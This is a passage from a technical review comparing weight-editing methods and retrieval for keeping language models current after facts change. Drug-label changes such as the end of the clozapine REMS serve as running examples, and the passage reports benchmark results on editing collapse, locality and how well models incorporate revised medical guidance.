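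Suppose the memory holds a new fact about who the US president is, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. The system may first generate the sub-question "Who is the First Lady?" The memory has no entry on that, so the model answers from its old weights and names the previous president's wife. The system would have retrieved the new fact if its first sub-question had been "Who is the US president?"

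The same could happen with clozapine. If the stored correction is "the clozapine REMS ended on 13 June 2025" and someone asks what a new pharmacy must do before stocking the drug, the model may generate a question about which registrations the pharmacy needs and search for that. If the search misses the correction, the model falls back on the old enrolment rule.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to search the memory before breaking up the question. The model picks the most relevant stored fact and uses the question that fact answers to guide the first step. If this fails, the system retries without the guidance. On 2,002 cases from MQuAKE, with all the corrections loaded together, the method using Llama 3 answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for the best earlier memory system and 4% for MEMIT. Without the guidance, the score fell to 42%.

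These scores are generous, since a case counted as correct if the model answered any one of three phrasings correctly. The model followed the right chain of facts in only 45% of cases. The method was also slow, at almost 15 seconds per case. Older results on MQuAKE also need some caution. In a version with 3,000 cases, Liu and colleagues counted 998 conflicts, in which the edit for one case could make the expected answer to another wrong.

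### Statutes and the cases they decide

The same problem is harder in law, because people usually want to know what a statute means for their case and rarely ask only what it says. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) built *LeKUBE*, a benchmark for updates to Chinese law, around this difference. They hired annotators from law schools to write plausible changes to the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. A change could alter the conduct a rule covers, the elements it requires or its legal consequences.

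For each change, the annotator also wrote a multiple-choice question about an invented case, with an answer that depended on the change. Other tasks ask the model to recite the new article, identify an article from its text, or judge whether a detail has changed. The benchmark also tests whether the model still knows the unchanged articles, whether more updates reduce accuracy, and whether the model retains early updates after later ones.

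The length of the material makes weight editing harder. An article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters, while the new answers in Meng and colleagues' benchmark for ROME average fewer than seven English letters. Much of a statute's effect depends on its conditions, which a short triple would omit.

After a statute changes, a court may still have to apply the earlier version, depending on when the events took place, how the two versions differ and how severe the penalties are. An update that erased the old rule would therefore make some answers about current cases wrong. The researchers found that existing update methods, including retrieval, fall notably short of what legal work requires. But the benchmark uses invented legal changes, so it can't show how models handle a real reform that news reports and commentary have already discussed.

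### When reading the text is enough

Supporters of retrieval answer that a model can reason from a new rule it reads as it would from any other text, so nobody has to edit the consequences into its weights. The evidence supports this when the right text is in the prompt. In RippleEdits, putting the fact in the prompt worked better than weight editing, and in *MedKIT*, providing the right abstract improved results on every kind of question. In FDARxBench, GPT-5.2 did far better with the relevant label passages than from memory, even when the answer required two sections.

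In all three tests, however, the researchers supplied the text. A deployed system has to find the text itself, and a consequence may depend on a document that seems unrelated to the question.

| Question | Text needed | Is a search likely to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a US pharmacy that never enrolled in the REMS dispense clozapine? | FDA's notice that the REMS has ended | Yes, because the question names the drug and the programme |
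| The clozapine REMS is over, so how often should a US patient in month eight have a blood test? | The current label | Perhaps, but the notice may match the question better |
| What can a US doctor offer a patient whom two schizophrenia drugs have not helped? | Treatment guidance, the clozapine label and FDA's notice | Probably not the notice, because the question mentions neither clozapine nor the REMS |

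In the last example, the model may recommend clozapine from the guidance and then add the old enrolment rule from memory. In MedKIT, keyword search found none of the right evidence in this kind of situation. A model with the change properly built into its weights would not need to search, which is still the best theoretical argument for editing. But no updating method in MedKIT built changes in this well, and the weight editors made treatment advice worse.

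Retrieval's failure looks easier to fix. A system could draft an answer, list the drugs it mentions, fetch the current label and recent notices for each, and revise the draft. This would take longer and would still depend on the draft naming the right drugs. Liu and colleagues' method also lets the available facts guide the reasoning, but they tested it on general knowledge rather than drug labels.

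Some consequences also appear in documents that the regulator does not publish. If the hospital in Ohio has a dispensing protocol that still requires pharmacists to check the REMS, FDA's notice makes the protocol outdated but does not change its text. A system that searches both documents may retrieve only the protocol, and the model's answer would then follow logically from outdated text.

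## Whether updates leave other facts and abilities intact

Most facts about clozapine stayed the same when its REMS ended. An update should not change those facts, facts about other drugs, or general abilities such as arithmetic. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editing methods, classifies the facts closest to an edit by whether they share its subject, relation or object.

| Shared part | Update | Question whose answer should not change | Right answer |
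|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The clozapine REMS ends | Does clozapine's US label carry a boxed warning about severe neutropenia? | Yes |
| Relation | The clozapine REMS ends | Must a US pharmacist check a test result for another drug whose own REMS requires it? | Yes |
| Object | Blujepa gains gonorrhoea as an approved use | Which bacterium causes gonorrhoea? | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* |

Testing each edit on a fresh copy of the model can't show how damage builds up over many edits. If each of the 123 products FDA approved in 2025 needed five triples, as clozapine does under one name, the model would need 615 edits for that year, not counting safety changes to older labels.

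### More than 1,000 edits in sequence

In a 2026 ICML paper, Ren and colleagues tested weight editors and correction memories on long sequences of edits, using new facts from ZsRE, a general question-answering dataset. The models wrote their answers without help, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. In a sample of 250 cases, its verdicts agreed with human ones 96% of the time.

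The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights after the full sequence of more than 1,000 edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
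| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

ROME, MEMIT and MEND left the model unable to answer anything, including questions it had answered correctly before. AlphaEdit was the only weight editor that still worked. SCR, which puts a stored correction in the prompt, scored better than AlphaEdit on every measure.

The locality scores look alarmingly low even for the unedited model because the test counts only answers that match the dataset's reference, which the model often never knew. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and only about a third of its answers matched the reference. AlphaEdit's 8.4% should therefore be compared with a baseline of 14.3%, which means the edited model lost about four in ten of the answers it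 used to get right.

Ren and colleagues also compared each answer with the one the model gave before editing. After the full sequence of edits, AlphaEdit left only 1.3% of the unrelated answers identical word for word. SCR left 46% identical, so adding text to the prompt also changes unrelated answers, although this measure counts even a harmless rewording as a change. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words before and after the edit. This comparison needs no reference answer and can detect a shift too small to change the reply.

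SCR's effect on other facts depended on the model. On a second dataset, which contains invented facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, SCR lowered Llama 3.1's locality score from 30.2% to 28.4% and an older Llama 2 model's score from 29.7% to 11.6%. AlphaEdit lowered Llama 3.1's score on this dataset much further, to 1.3%.

The weight editors failed at very different points. The table shows the reliability of Llama 3.1 on ZsRE as edits accumulated.

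| Edits made | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 79% | 80% | 18% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| 20 | 83% | 73% | 43% | 0% |
| 50 | 83% | 75% | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 615 edits a year, ROME would break down within the first month and MEMIT before the end of the second year. MEMIT collapses abruptly, so the developer could not have predicted the failure from good results in the first months.

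AlphaEdit's better results did not hold for every model. After sequential editing, it scored close to zero in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and none of the settings the researchers tried fixed this. In Llama 2 13B, its reliability was 28%.

AlphaEdit also did poorly when the updates described events, which resemble FDA decisions more closely than single triples do. The researchers had GPT-4o break each event into triples for the weight editors and gave SCR the original text. In Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit reduced the locality score from 56.7% to 20.0%, while SCR reduced it to 50.9%.

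AlphaEdit's advantage is that it answers faster. Each edit took 14 seconds, after which an answer took 0.83 seconds. SCR needed no editing time but took 1.75 seconds per answer with 1,000 stored facts. At these speeds, AlphaEdit's faster answers would make up for the time spent on 1,000 edits after about 15,000 answers. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but its answers would be less accurate than with SCR.

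Editing the weights and also putting the correction in the prompt can work worse than putting it in the prompt alone. When the researchers added SCR's retrieval step to the model edited with AlphaEdit, reliability was 82%, similar to the 84% for SCR with the original weights, but portability was 27%, compared with 46%. Heavy editing evidently made the model worse at reasoning from text it was given.

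### Models that reason before answering

Ren and colleagues repeated the ZsRE test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Method | Reliability, one edit | Locality, one edit | Reliability, sequence | Locality, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 15.5% | 3% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 36% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| MEND | 36% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
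| AlphaEdit | 43% | 13.5% | 46% | 8% |
| GRACE | 31% | 15.5% | 38% | 15.5% |
| SCR | 85% | 15.5% | 90% | 15.5% |

Even a single edit worked less than half the time, and the researchers' examples suggest why. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to "Dagobert". The edited model's reasoning began with that name, then questioned it and ended at Clovis I, a Frankish king, who was neither the new answer nor the correct one. Another edited model stopped addressing the question. A model edited for clozapine could likewise start with "no", draw on years of text about the REMS, and conclude that the pharmacist must check after all.

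The same experiments provide one of the better arguments for editing. The researchers tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, including two years of a US competition for strong high-school students. The unedited model averaged 53.5%. After 100 edits, it averaged 53.1% with AlphaEdit and zero with ROME. On three broader tests of science and general knowledge, the average fell only from 54.2% to 52.9% with AlphaEdit.

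AlphaEdit can preserve a model's general abilities while damaging its recall of particular facts. A developer could not tell from mathematics scores whether the model would still give the correct clozapine testing schedule.

### Why repeated edits might do damage

Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the geometry of a model's internal vectors. They ran 100,000 text samples through each model and recorded the vectors that its feed-forward networks produced. They then used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how much the vectors vary along it. In Llama 3.1, the vectors vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others.

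An edit that moves a vector by a given amount may be trivial in a strong direction and overwhelming in a weak one. The researchers express this as a relative change:

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Here n is the number of samples, cₖ is the change the edit causes along direction k, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the signal in that direction before the edit. When Rₖ is above 1, the change is larger than the typical signal. The table applies the same change, 0.01, to the strongest and weakest directions measured in layer 30 of Llama 3.1.

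| Direction | Singular value σₖ | Typical signal, σₖ/√n | Change cₖ | Relative change Rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 4,922 | 15.6 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Weakest | 0.0000385 | 0.00000012 | 0.01 | about 82,000 |

The argument depends on the assumptions that the model has such weak directions, that one edit changes the model's vectors only slightly, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits. Under these assumptions, if every edit pushed the same way, the distortion would grow in proportion to the number of edits.

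The measurements support the first assumption well, but the third soon fails. The researchers compared the ten strongest directions before and after editing with ROME, and the alignment score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 after 10 edits and 0.27 after 20. They argue that this loss of alignment makes the real damage worse than their formula predicts. That is plausible, but it means the formula doesn't describe a long sequence of edits.

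A model can also answer correctly despite a distorted vector. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit raised Rₖ above 1 in at least 99.9% of directions in all six layers reported for Llama 3.1. Yet about 80% of single edits worked, and the three methods later behaved very differently. In longer sequences of edits, higher Rₖ was associated with lower reliability for MEMIT and ROME, but the researchers found no clear relationship for AlphaEdit. Both the distortion and the damage tend to increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if one did not cause the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory" and do not rule out better weight editors.

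In a rival account, the danger comes from changing the strong directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied the same decomposition to the weight matrices themselves. They rebuilt the matrices of a Llama 3 model from only their strongest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, and the model kept about 63% of its performance on language tests. They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Performance fell sharply when they changed the strong directions, but little or not at all when they changed the weakest.

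This is more direct evidence, because the researchers made the changes themselves and observed the result. Both accounts can be partly true, since one concerns the vectors a model produces and the other its weights. Ren and colleagues also claim only that weak directions are easily distorted, not that they are important. But Zhang and colleagues found that confining edits to weak directions helped, when it should have made matters worse if those directions were the main danger.

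### Newer methods for thousands of edits

The REVIVE method works with existing editors. It splits each proposed change into components and deletes any that involve a strong direction of the original matrix. The researchers made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in 100 rounds of 100. Models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their performance on language tests on average. Without REVIVE, the performance of models edited with MEMIT was near zero after 3,000 edits, and that of models edited with AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000.

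The effect of an edit on other facts depended on how closely those facts resembled the edited one. ZsRE checks for side effects with unrelated questions, while CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for ROME, uses questions about similar subjects that shared the edited fact's old answer.

| Llama 3 after 10,000 edits | New answers (ZsRE) | Unrelated facts (ZsRE) | Similar subjects (CounterFact) |
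|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 35.7% | 31.8% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 1.4% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 83.5% | 32.0% | 62.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 90.6% | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 93.4% | 31.7% | 60.2% |

REVIVE fully protected unrelated facts but not facts about similar subjects, where the model's CounterFact score fell from 89.7% to 62.2%. The test compares only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and the fall removed more than two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. Drug facts are much more like the similar subjects than the unrelated questions.

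AlphaEdit's good ZsRE scores here also conflict with other results. Wang and colleagues, who built MEMOIR, measured AlphaEdit's reliability on the same dataset at 2% after 7,000 edits. They applied the edits one at a time, while Zhang and colleagues applied them in batches, which may explain part of the difference.

The order in which edits arrive should not matter in principle. MEMIT can make 10,000 edits at once without ruining a model, so the damage must come from the way successive edits build on each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, published a way to remove this difference in November. Their method keeps two running totals:

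A = λ₁ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁ Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

Each kᵢ is the key of an edited fact, rᵢ is the difference between the desired output and the original model's output, and K₀ holds the keys to protect. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the new and old facts count. Each new edit adds one term to both A and B, and the edited matrix is always W₀ + BA⁻¹, where W₀ is the original matrix. The weights after any number of edits are therefore the same as if the developer had made all the edits at once.

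The researchers also derived a worst-case limit on how much edits can add to the size of the weights. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. For methods that protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, it grows with 1 + log t, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits. For the new method, it stays at 1 on the same scale.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 single edits. The last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

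| Dataset and edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

In the same study, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down in Llama 3 after about 2,000 edits, so this is a large improvement. At 615 edits a year, a developer would take 16 years to reach 10,000. However, the figures start at 1,000 edits and don't show how much the first 1,000 harmed the model. The low locality on CounterFact also suggests that edits still affect similar facts. The exact match with batch editing holds only when the developer edits one layer or treats each layer separately. Even an exact match would not stop edits from affecting facts with overlapping keys, as the two-dimensional example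 of ROME showed.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) measures directly how much an edit harms other abilities. The researchers choose questions that represent the abilities to preserve and calculate how quickly errors on them would rise as the weights move in each direction. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the harm is approximately ½ΔθᵀGΔθ, where the matrix G describes the curvature of the error. The method removes the parts of each edit that would raise errors sharply and keeps the rest. It lowered general abilities by less than 1% on average in tests where the models wrote their own answers. Once G had been calculated, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one graphics processor. A developer could include questions on current drug labels in the protected set, though the researchers did not test this.

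*HiEdit* reports general language performance close to the unedited model's after 20,000 edits from ZsRE. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results up to 2 million edits, but it used a language-model judge only on ZsRE, because of the cost, and did not use one to evaluate models after 2 million edits. UltraEdit uses lifelong normalization, which adapts each edit to the current state of the model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that with this technique, early edits can make later ones more successful, the opposite of the usual pattern.

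### Updating only a memory inside the model

Some researchers limit interference by designing models with a part that is easier to update. One such part is a memory layer, a large table of learned vectors from which the model reads only a few entries for each token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes training only the entries that new material uses heavily and other text uses rarely, and keeping the other weights fixed. On factual questions, this method caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning than training all the weights or using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. The researchers still call retrieval the "natural present-day solution" for factual tasks, and present their method as a step towards models that keep learning more broadly.

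That approach needs a model with memory layers, which *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds to existing models. The updated models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas training all the weights taught the models less and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

*EngramEdit* (2026) changes stored vectors for short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits from CounterFact, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score for recognizing whether two sentences mean the same thing fell further. The method penalizes large changes to entries that the model uses for many texts. But if the entry for "clozapine" were edited, the model would still use it for every question that names the drug, including questions about blood tests.

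### Few tests on closely related medical facts

The results for thousands of edits come from general datasets such as ZsRE and CounterFact, whose facts mostly concern unconnected people, places and works. A drug label has dozens of facts about one subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses editing several facts about the same subject. On Llama 3.1, its method scored 67.3% overall after 20 sequential edits and 59.2% after 40. Clozapine alone could need fifteen edits, including those for its brand names.

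Medical tests have been much smaller, and Xia and colleagues stopped at 100 edits. *MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that read medical images, tests locality with questions that are medically related to the edit but independent of it, but its main comparison covers single edits. *MedKIT* comes closest to the conditions a drug database would create. In its tests, AlphaEdit and MEMIT badly damaged neighbouring facts after only 283 updates.

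REVIVE, CrispEdit and the batch-equivalent method might do better on such a test. A developer could find out by writing a fixed set of questions about each drug's doses, warnings, exceptions and foreign rules, and testing the model on them before and after every batch of edits. For clozapine, the questions would need to cover the neutrophil counts for stopping and resuming treatment, because a model that confused the two could still pass every general test in these studies.

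## Whether retrieval finds the new text and the model follows it

Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the damage that long sequences of edits can do. But the search may miss the current text, or the model may receive the text and still answer wrongly. Suppose a pharmacist asks the Ohio hospital's system whether to check a blood count before dispensing clozapine. The search may return only the hospital's old dispensing protocol, in which case a better model probably won't help. The model may also recommend the check even after receiving FDA's notice, and improving the search won't fix that.

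A simple sum combines the two failures:

P(correct) = r·u + (1 − r)·m

r is the chance that the search finds the right text, u is the chance that the model then uses it correctly, and m is the chance that the model answers correctly from memory when the search fails. For a rule that changed after training, m is usually low. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Poor search (r = 0.4) | Good search (r = 0.95) |
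|---|---|---|
| u = 0.8, m = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.765 |
| Perfect use of the text (u = 1, m = 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.955 |
| Updated weights (u = 0.8, m = 0.7) | 0.74 | 0.795 |

When the search is poor, raising its success rate to 0.95 adds 38.5 percentage points. Having the model always follow the retrieved text adds only 8 points when the search is poor, but 19 once it is good. Updating the weights raises m, which helps a great deal when the search often fails and very little when it rarely does.

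### Opposite results from the same model

Retrieval added little in *MedKIT*, whereas SCR, which searches a store of short facts, beat every editing method that Ren and colleagues tested. Both studies included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, so model size doesn't explain the difference. The table compares these two tests with Lewis and colleagues' test on British guidelines. The MedKIT figures are averages over five models, and the SCR figures are for Llama 3.1 on ZsRE.

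| | *MedKIT*, keyword search | Ren and colleagues, SCR | Lewis and colleagues, NICE guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Abstracts of cancer studies | 1,301 short facts | 10,195 guideline passages |
| Text given to the model | Top three abstracts | The matching fact, if any, from the top three | Top ten passages |
| Right text found | 40% | At least 84% (inferred) | 99% |
| Scoring | Choice among three labels | A larger model compares the answer with the reference | Share of claims that the source supports |
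| Score without and with retrieval | 35%, 46% | 3%, 84% | 60%, 99% (GPT-4.1) |

The 84% in the middle column is a minimum, calculated backward from SCR's score. Even if the model used every retrieved fact correctly, SCR must have supplied the right fact at least (0.844 − 0.027)/(1 − 0.027) = 84% of the time to reach that score.

The stored text probably matters most. An SCR fact nearly repeats the question it answers. One example in *Knowledge Updating?* asks which family Epaspidoceras belongs to, and that unusual name makes the stored fact easy to find. MedKIT's questions name cancers and treatments that occur in many studies, so a search has to find the one abstract with the right combination.

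Short facts are also easier for models to use. In MedKIT, the models answered about 63% of the original questions correctly when the prompt contained the right abstract, and about 95% when it contained the correct comparison itself. But the abstract worked slightly better for treatment advice, so a short statement is not always the best thing to store.

SCR was also more reliable when the search returned more facts. With 100 stored facts, its reliability was 80% when the search returned one fact, 95% with three and 97% with five. Reliability fell from 95% with 100 stored facts to 85% with 1,000, although the weights never changed. A larger store is harder to search, but the larger test also included different questions, which may have contributed to the drop.

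Part of the contrast comes from how the tests are scored. A model that guesses among MedKIT's three labels is right a third of the time, so retrieval could add at most 65 points on MedKIT, compared with 97 on the other test.

### Checking the sum against MedKIT

MedKIT's results provide a test of the sum. If a failed search leaves the model's answer unchanged, the gain from retrieval should be r(u − m), the search's success rate times the gain from having the right abstract.

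| Question | Right abstract found by keyword search | Gain with the right abstract | Predicted gain from retrieval | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Reworded | 49% | 19 | 9 | −1 |
| Reversed | 40% | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Open comparison | 32% | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Treatment advice | 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is correct for the original questions and for treatment advice, but too high for the others. It is also too high for search by meaning, which found the right abstract for 27% of the original questions but produced no improvement.

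The sum wrongly treats a failed search as if the model received no text. In MedKIT, the model always received three abstracts, and the wrong ones may have misled it. The right abstract may also be harder to use alongside two others. SCR reduces this problem by having the model discard facts that don't apply. But misleading abstracts should have hurt performance on the original questions too, so they can't be the whole explanation.

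The researchers also ran a version in which the index started empty and added only the new evidence from each weekly batch. The search then found the right abstract much more often. Accuracy improved on the original questions but still hardly improved on reworded ones.

For clozapine, this supports the filters on country and date. It also means a good search score alone is weak evidence that the answers will be right.

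### Incomplete answers with the new guidance in the prompt

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models use new text when they don't have to search for it. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, dates from October 2026 and contains 1,709 revisions to clinical guideline recommendations. For each revision, they gave the model the old recommendation and supporting evidence from the new guideline, each with its year, and asked it to update the recommendation.

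GPT-5 extracted the revisions from pairs of old and new guidelines, then checked them in a separate step. It also judged the models' answers for recognition (whether the answer reflects the direction of the change), clinical correctness (whether it is consistent with the current guidance) and full incorporation (whether it includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as the patients, doses and thresholds concerned).

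The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation | Gap between recognition and full incorporation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
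| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models, yet more than a fifth of its answers left out or changed something important. Larger models generally did better, but no comparison within a model family showed a statistically significant reduction in the gap. Medical training gave no clear advantage.

u therefore depends on what counts as correct use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 0.92 if a clinically correct answer is enough and 0.78 if the answer must also be complete. The stricter standard is often the relevant one for drug rules. For example, a model could recognize that Europe's clozapine schedule is lighter but leave out the condition for yearly tests.

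The gap between recognizing a revision and fully incorporating it was widest for replacements, in which new guidance takes the place of old guidance on the same point. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Removals had the highest rate of full incorporation, at 72.0%. The benchmark has only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the differences across all 12 kinds of revision were not statistically significant. Length was more clearly associated with full incorporation, the odds of which fell by about half for each standard deviation increase in the length of the new recommendation.

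Two physicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 92.3% recognized the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5's verdicts on the same answers were slightly more lenient, with 57.3% rated as fully incorporating the revision. Of the 144 answers the physicians considered incomplete, 61 were also clinically incorrect. The other 83 were acceptable despite the omission, so the share of incomplete answers overstates how often patients would get wrong advice. The sample deliberately included extra replacements and other selected types, so its percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

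### Telling the model to prefer the revision

One remedy is to instruct the model to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on all 1,709 revisions.

| | Standard prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Clinical correctness | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Full incorporation | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Answers that kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
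| Answers that mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The instruction reduced outdated content and slightly improved clinical correctness. The change in full incorporation was too small to distinguish from chance, which makes sense because outdated content was a minor part of the problem. Under the standard prompt, the last two groups together made up at most 10.4% of answers, while 41.5% of answers were incomplete. Most of the incomplete answers must have failed in other ways, such as leaving out a condition or getting the strength of the advice wrong.

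Outdated content was more common when a revision changed part of an existing recommendation than when it added a new one. It appeared in 10.7% of answers about changes in strength or certainty, 9.2% of those about narrower groups of patients, and 3.0% of those about new recommendations. The clozapine decision was a partial change, so a developer should test such revisions separately.

ChronoEvo can't show how often a model's memory overrides the text it reads, because the prompt included the old recommendation and a model could have copied outdated content from it. The researchers also tested models with only the old recommendation and with no guidance, but they didn't test them with only the new evidence, which would have separated memory from copying.

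The task may also make models look worse than they are. The prompt asked for a concise answer, which encourages omissions, and the researchers turned off Qwen3-4B's option to reason before answering. If the reference answer included a detail that was missing from the extracts of a new guideline, a model could not have learned it from them.

### Agreeing with both versions

A user may also include outdated advice in the question, for example by asking whether to follow a rule that has ended. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* with a benchmark called ConflictMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines and wrote an incompatible "outdated" version of each. For example, they might change an age limit from 60 to 70 or replace one drug with another.

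A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Ten of the 11 added a complicating factor, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or lack of money. The tested models had to endorse or reject the advice.

GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates were 92% and 27.8%. GPT-4o had the highest average of the seven models, at 65%, while a model that agreed with everything would average 50%. The researchers invented the outdated advice, so the models are unlikely to have learned most of it in training. The low rejection rates therefore suggest that the models tend to agree with plausible advice, more than they suggest that the models learned outdated facts.

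The researchers also measured how often a model contradicted itself by endorsing both versions, as a share of the cases where it endorsed at least one. They then added retrieval from a store of the 195 current recommendations, placing two in each prompt. The search found the right one 92% of the time.

Retrieval made every model better at endorsing current advice, and most models contradicted themselves less. But contradictions rose from 45% to 70% in Llama 3 8B and from 34% to 40% in Ministral 8B, and both models became worse at rejecting outdated advice. The researchers suggest that a retrieved recommendation can seem to support an outdated one when the difference between them is subtle. A small model given "adults under 60" may accept advice about adults under 70 because everything else matches.

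A system for drug labels could face the same problem if a pharmacist asks whether the neutrophil threshold for stopping clozapine is 1,000, when the label gives that figure for resuming it. The system could prompt the model to state the current rule before comparing it with the user's version, although this study did not test that.

### Earlier rules and wrong documents

TempoMed, the collection of guideline histories from which Zeng and colleagues built ChronoEvo, also tests knowledge of earlier recommendations. Zeng and colleagues report that models struggled with these and gave inconsistent answers about different times, and that letting them search as agents helped only to a limited extent. Even if a date filter finds the clozapine rules for April 2025, the model still has to treat a superseded rule as correct for that date.

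A model that follows retrieved text can repeat its errors. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark from the team that built FineTuneBench, altered the answers in documents about drug dosages and other subjects, with changes ranging from subtle to absurd. Across all subjects, the six models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered value was implausible. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studies how models respond to counterfactual medical evidence.

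ClashEval tested old models, but its result helps explain why outdated documents are dangerous. A superseded dose was once official and still looks plausible, so a model may well accept it.

### Would updating the weights remove the conflict?

If the weights already contained the new rule, the model's memory would agree with the retrieved text, and the model could still answer correctly when the search failed. This is the best argument for using both methods. In the sum, a weight update raises m and might also raise u, but an edit that damages the model's ability to reason from text would lower u.

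Ren and colleagues tested SCR with and without AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1. SCR alone did better after the full sequence of edits. The table shows reliability and portability after fewer edits.

| Facts updated | Reliability, SCR alone | Reliability, both | Portability, SCR alone | Portability, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.0% | 89.0% | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| 500 | 90.8% | 90.6% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
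| 1,000 | 84.8% | 85.3% | 46.3% | 29.5% |

Adding AlphaEdit to SCR brought almost no benefit. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit alone answered 74% of the original questions correctly. If all of SCR's errors had come from failed searches, and the edited model had answered 74% of those questions correctly too, the combination would have reached about 96%, but it reached only 85.3%. SCR's errors may have had other causes, the same questions may have been hard for both methods, or editing may have made the model worse at using retrieved text. The sharp fall in portability supports the last explanation.

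SCR alone had the highest average over the four measures at every number of edits. MEMIT with SCR did slightly better than SCR alone on reworded questions after 10 edits, but scored zero on all four measures after 500.

Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained three small models to prefer the current recommendation in each pair. In Llama 3 8B, DPO alone reduced contradictions only from 45% to 43%, but adding retrieval brought them down to 26%. In Ministral 8B, DPO and retrieval together reduced contradictions from 34% to 10%. The combination also gave the best overall accuracy in all three models.

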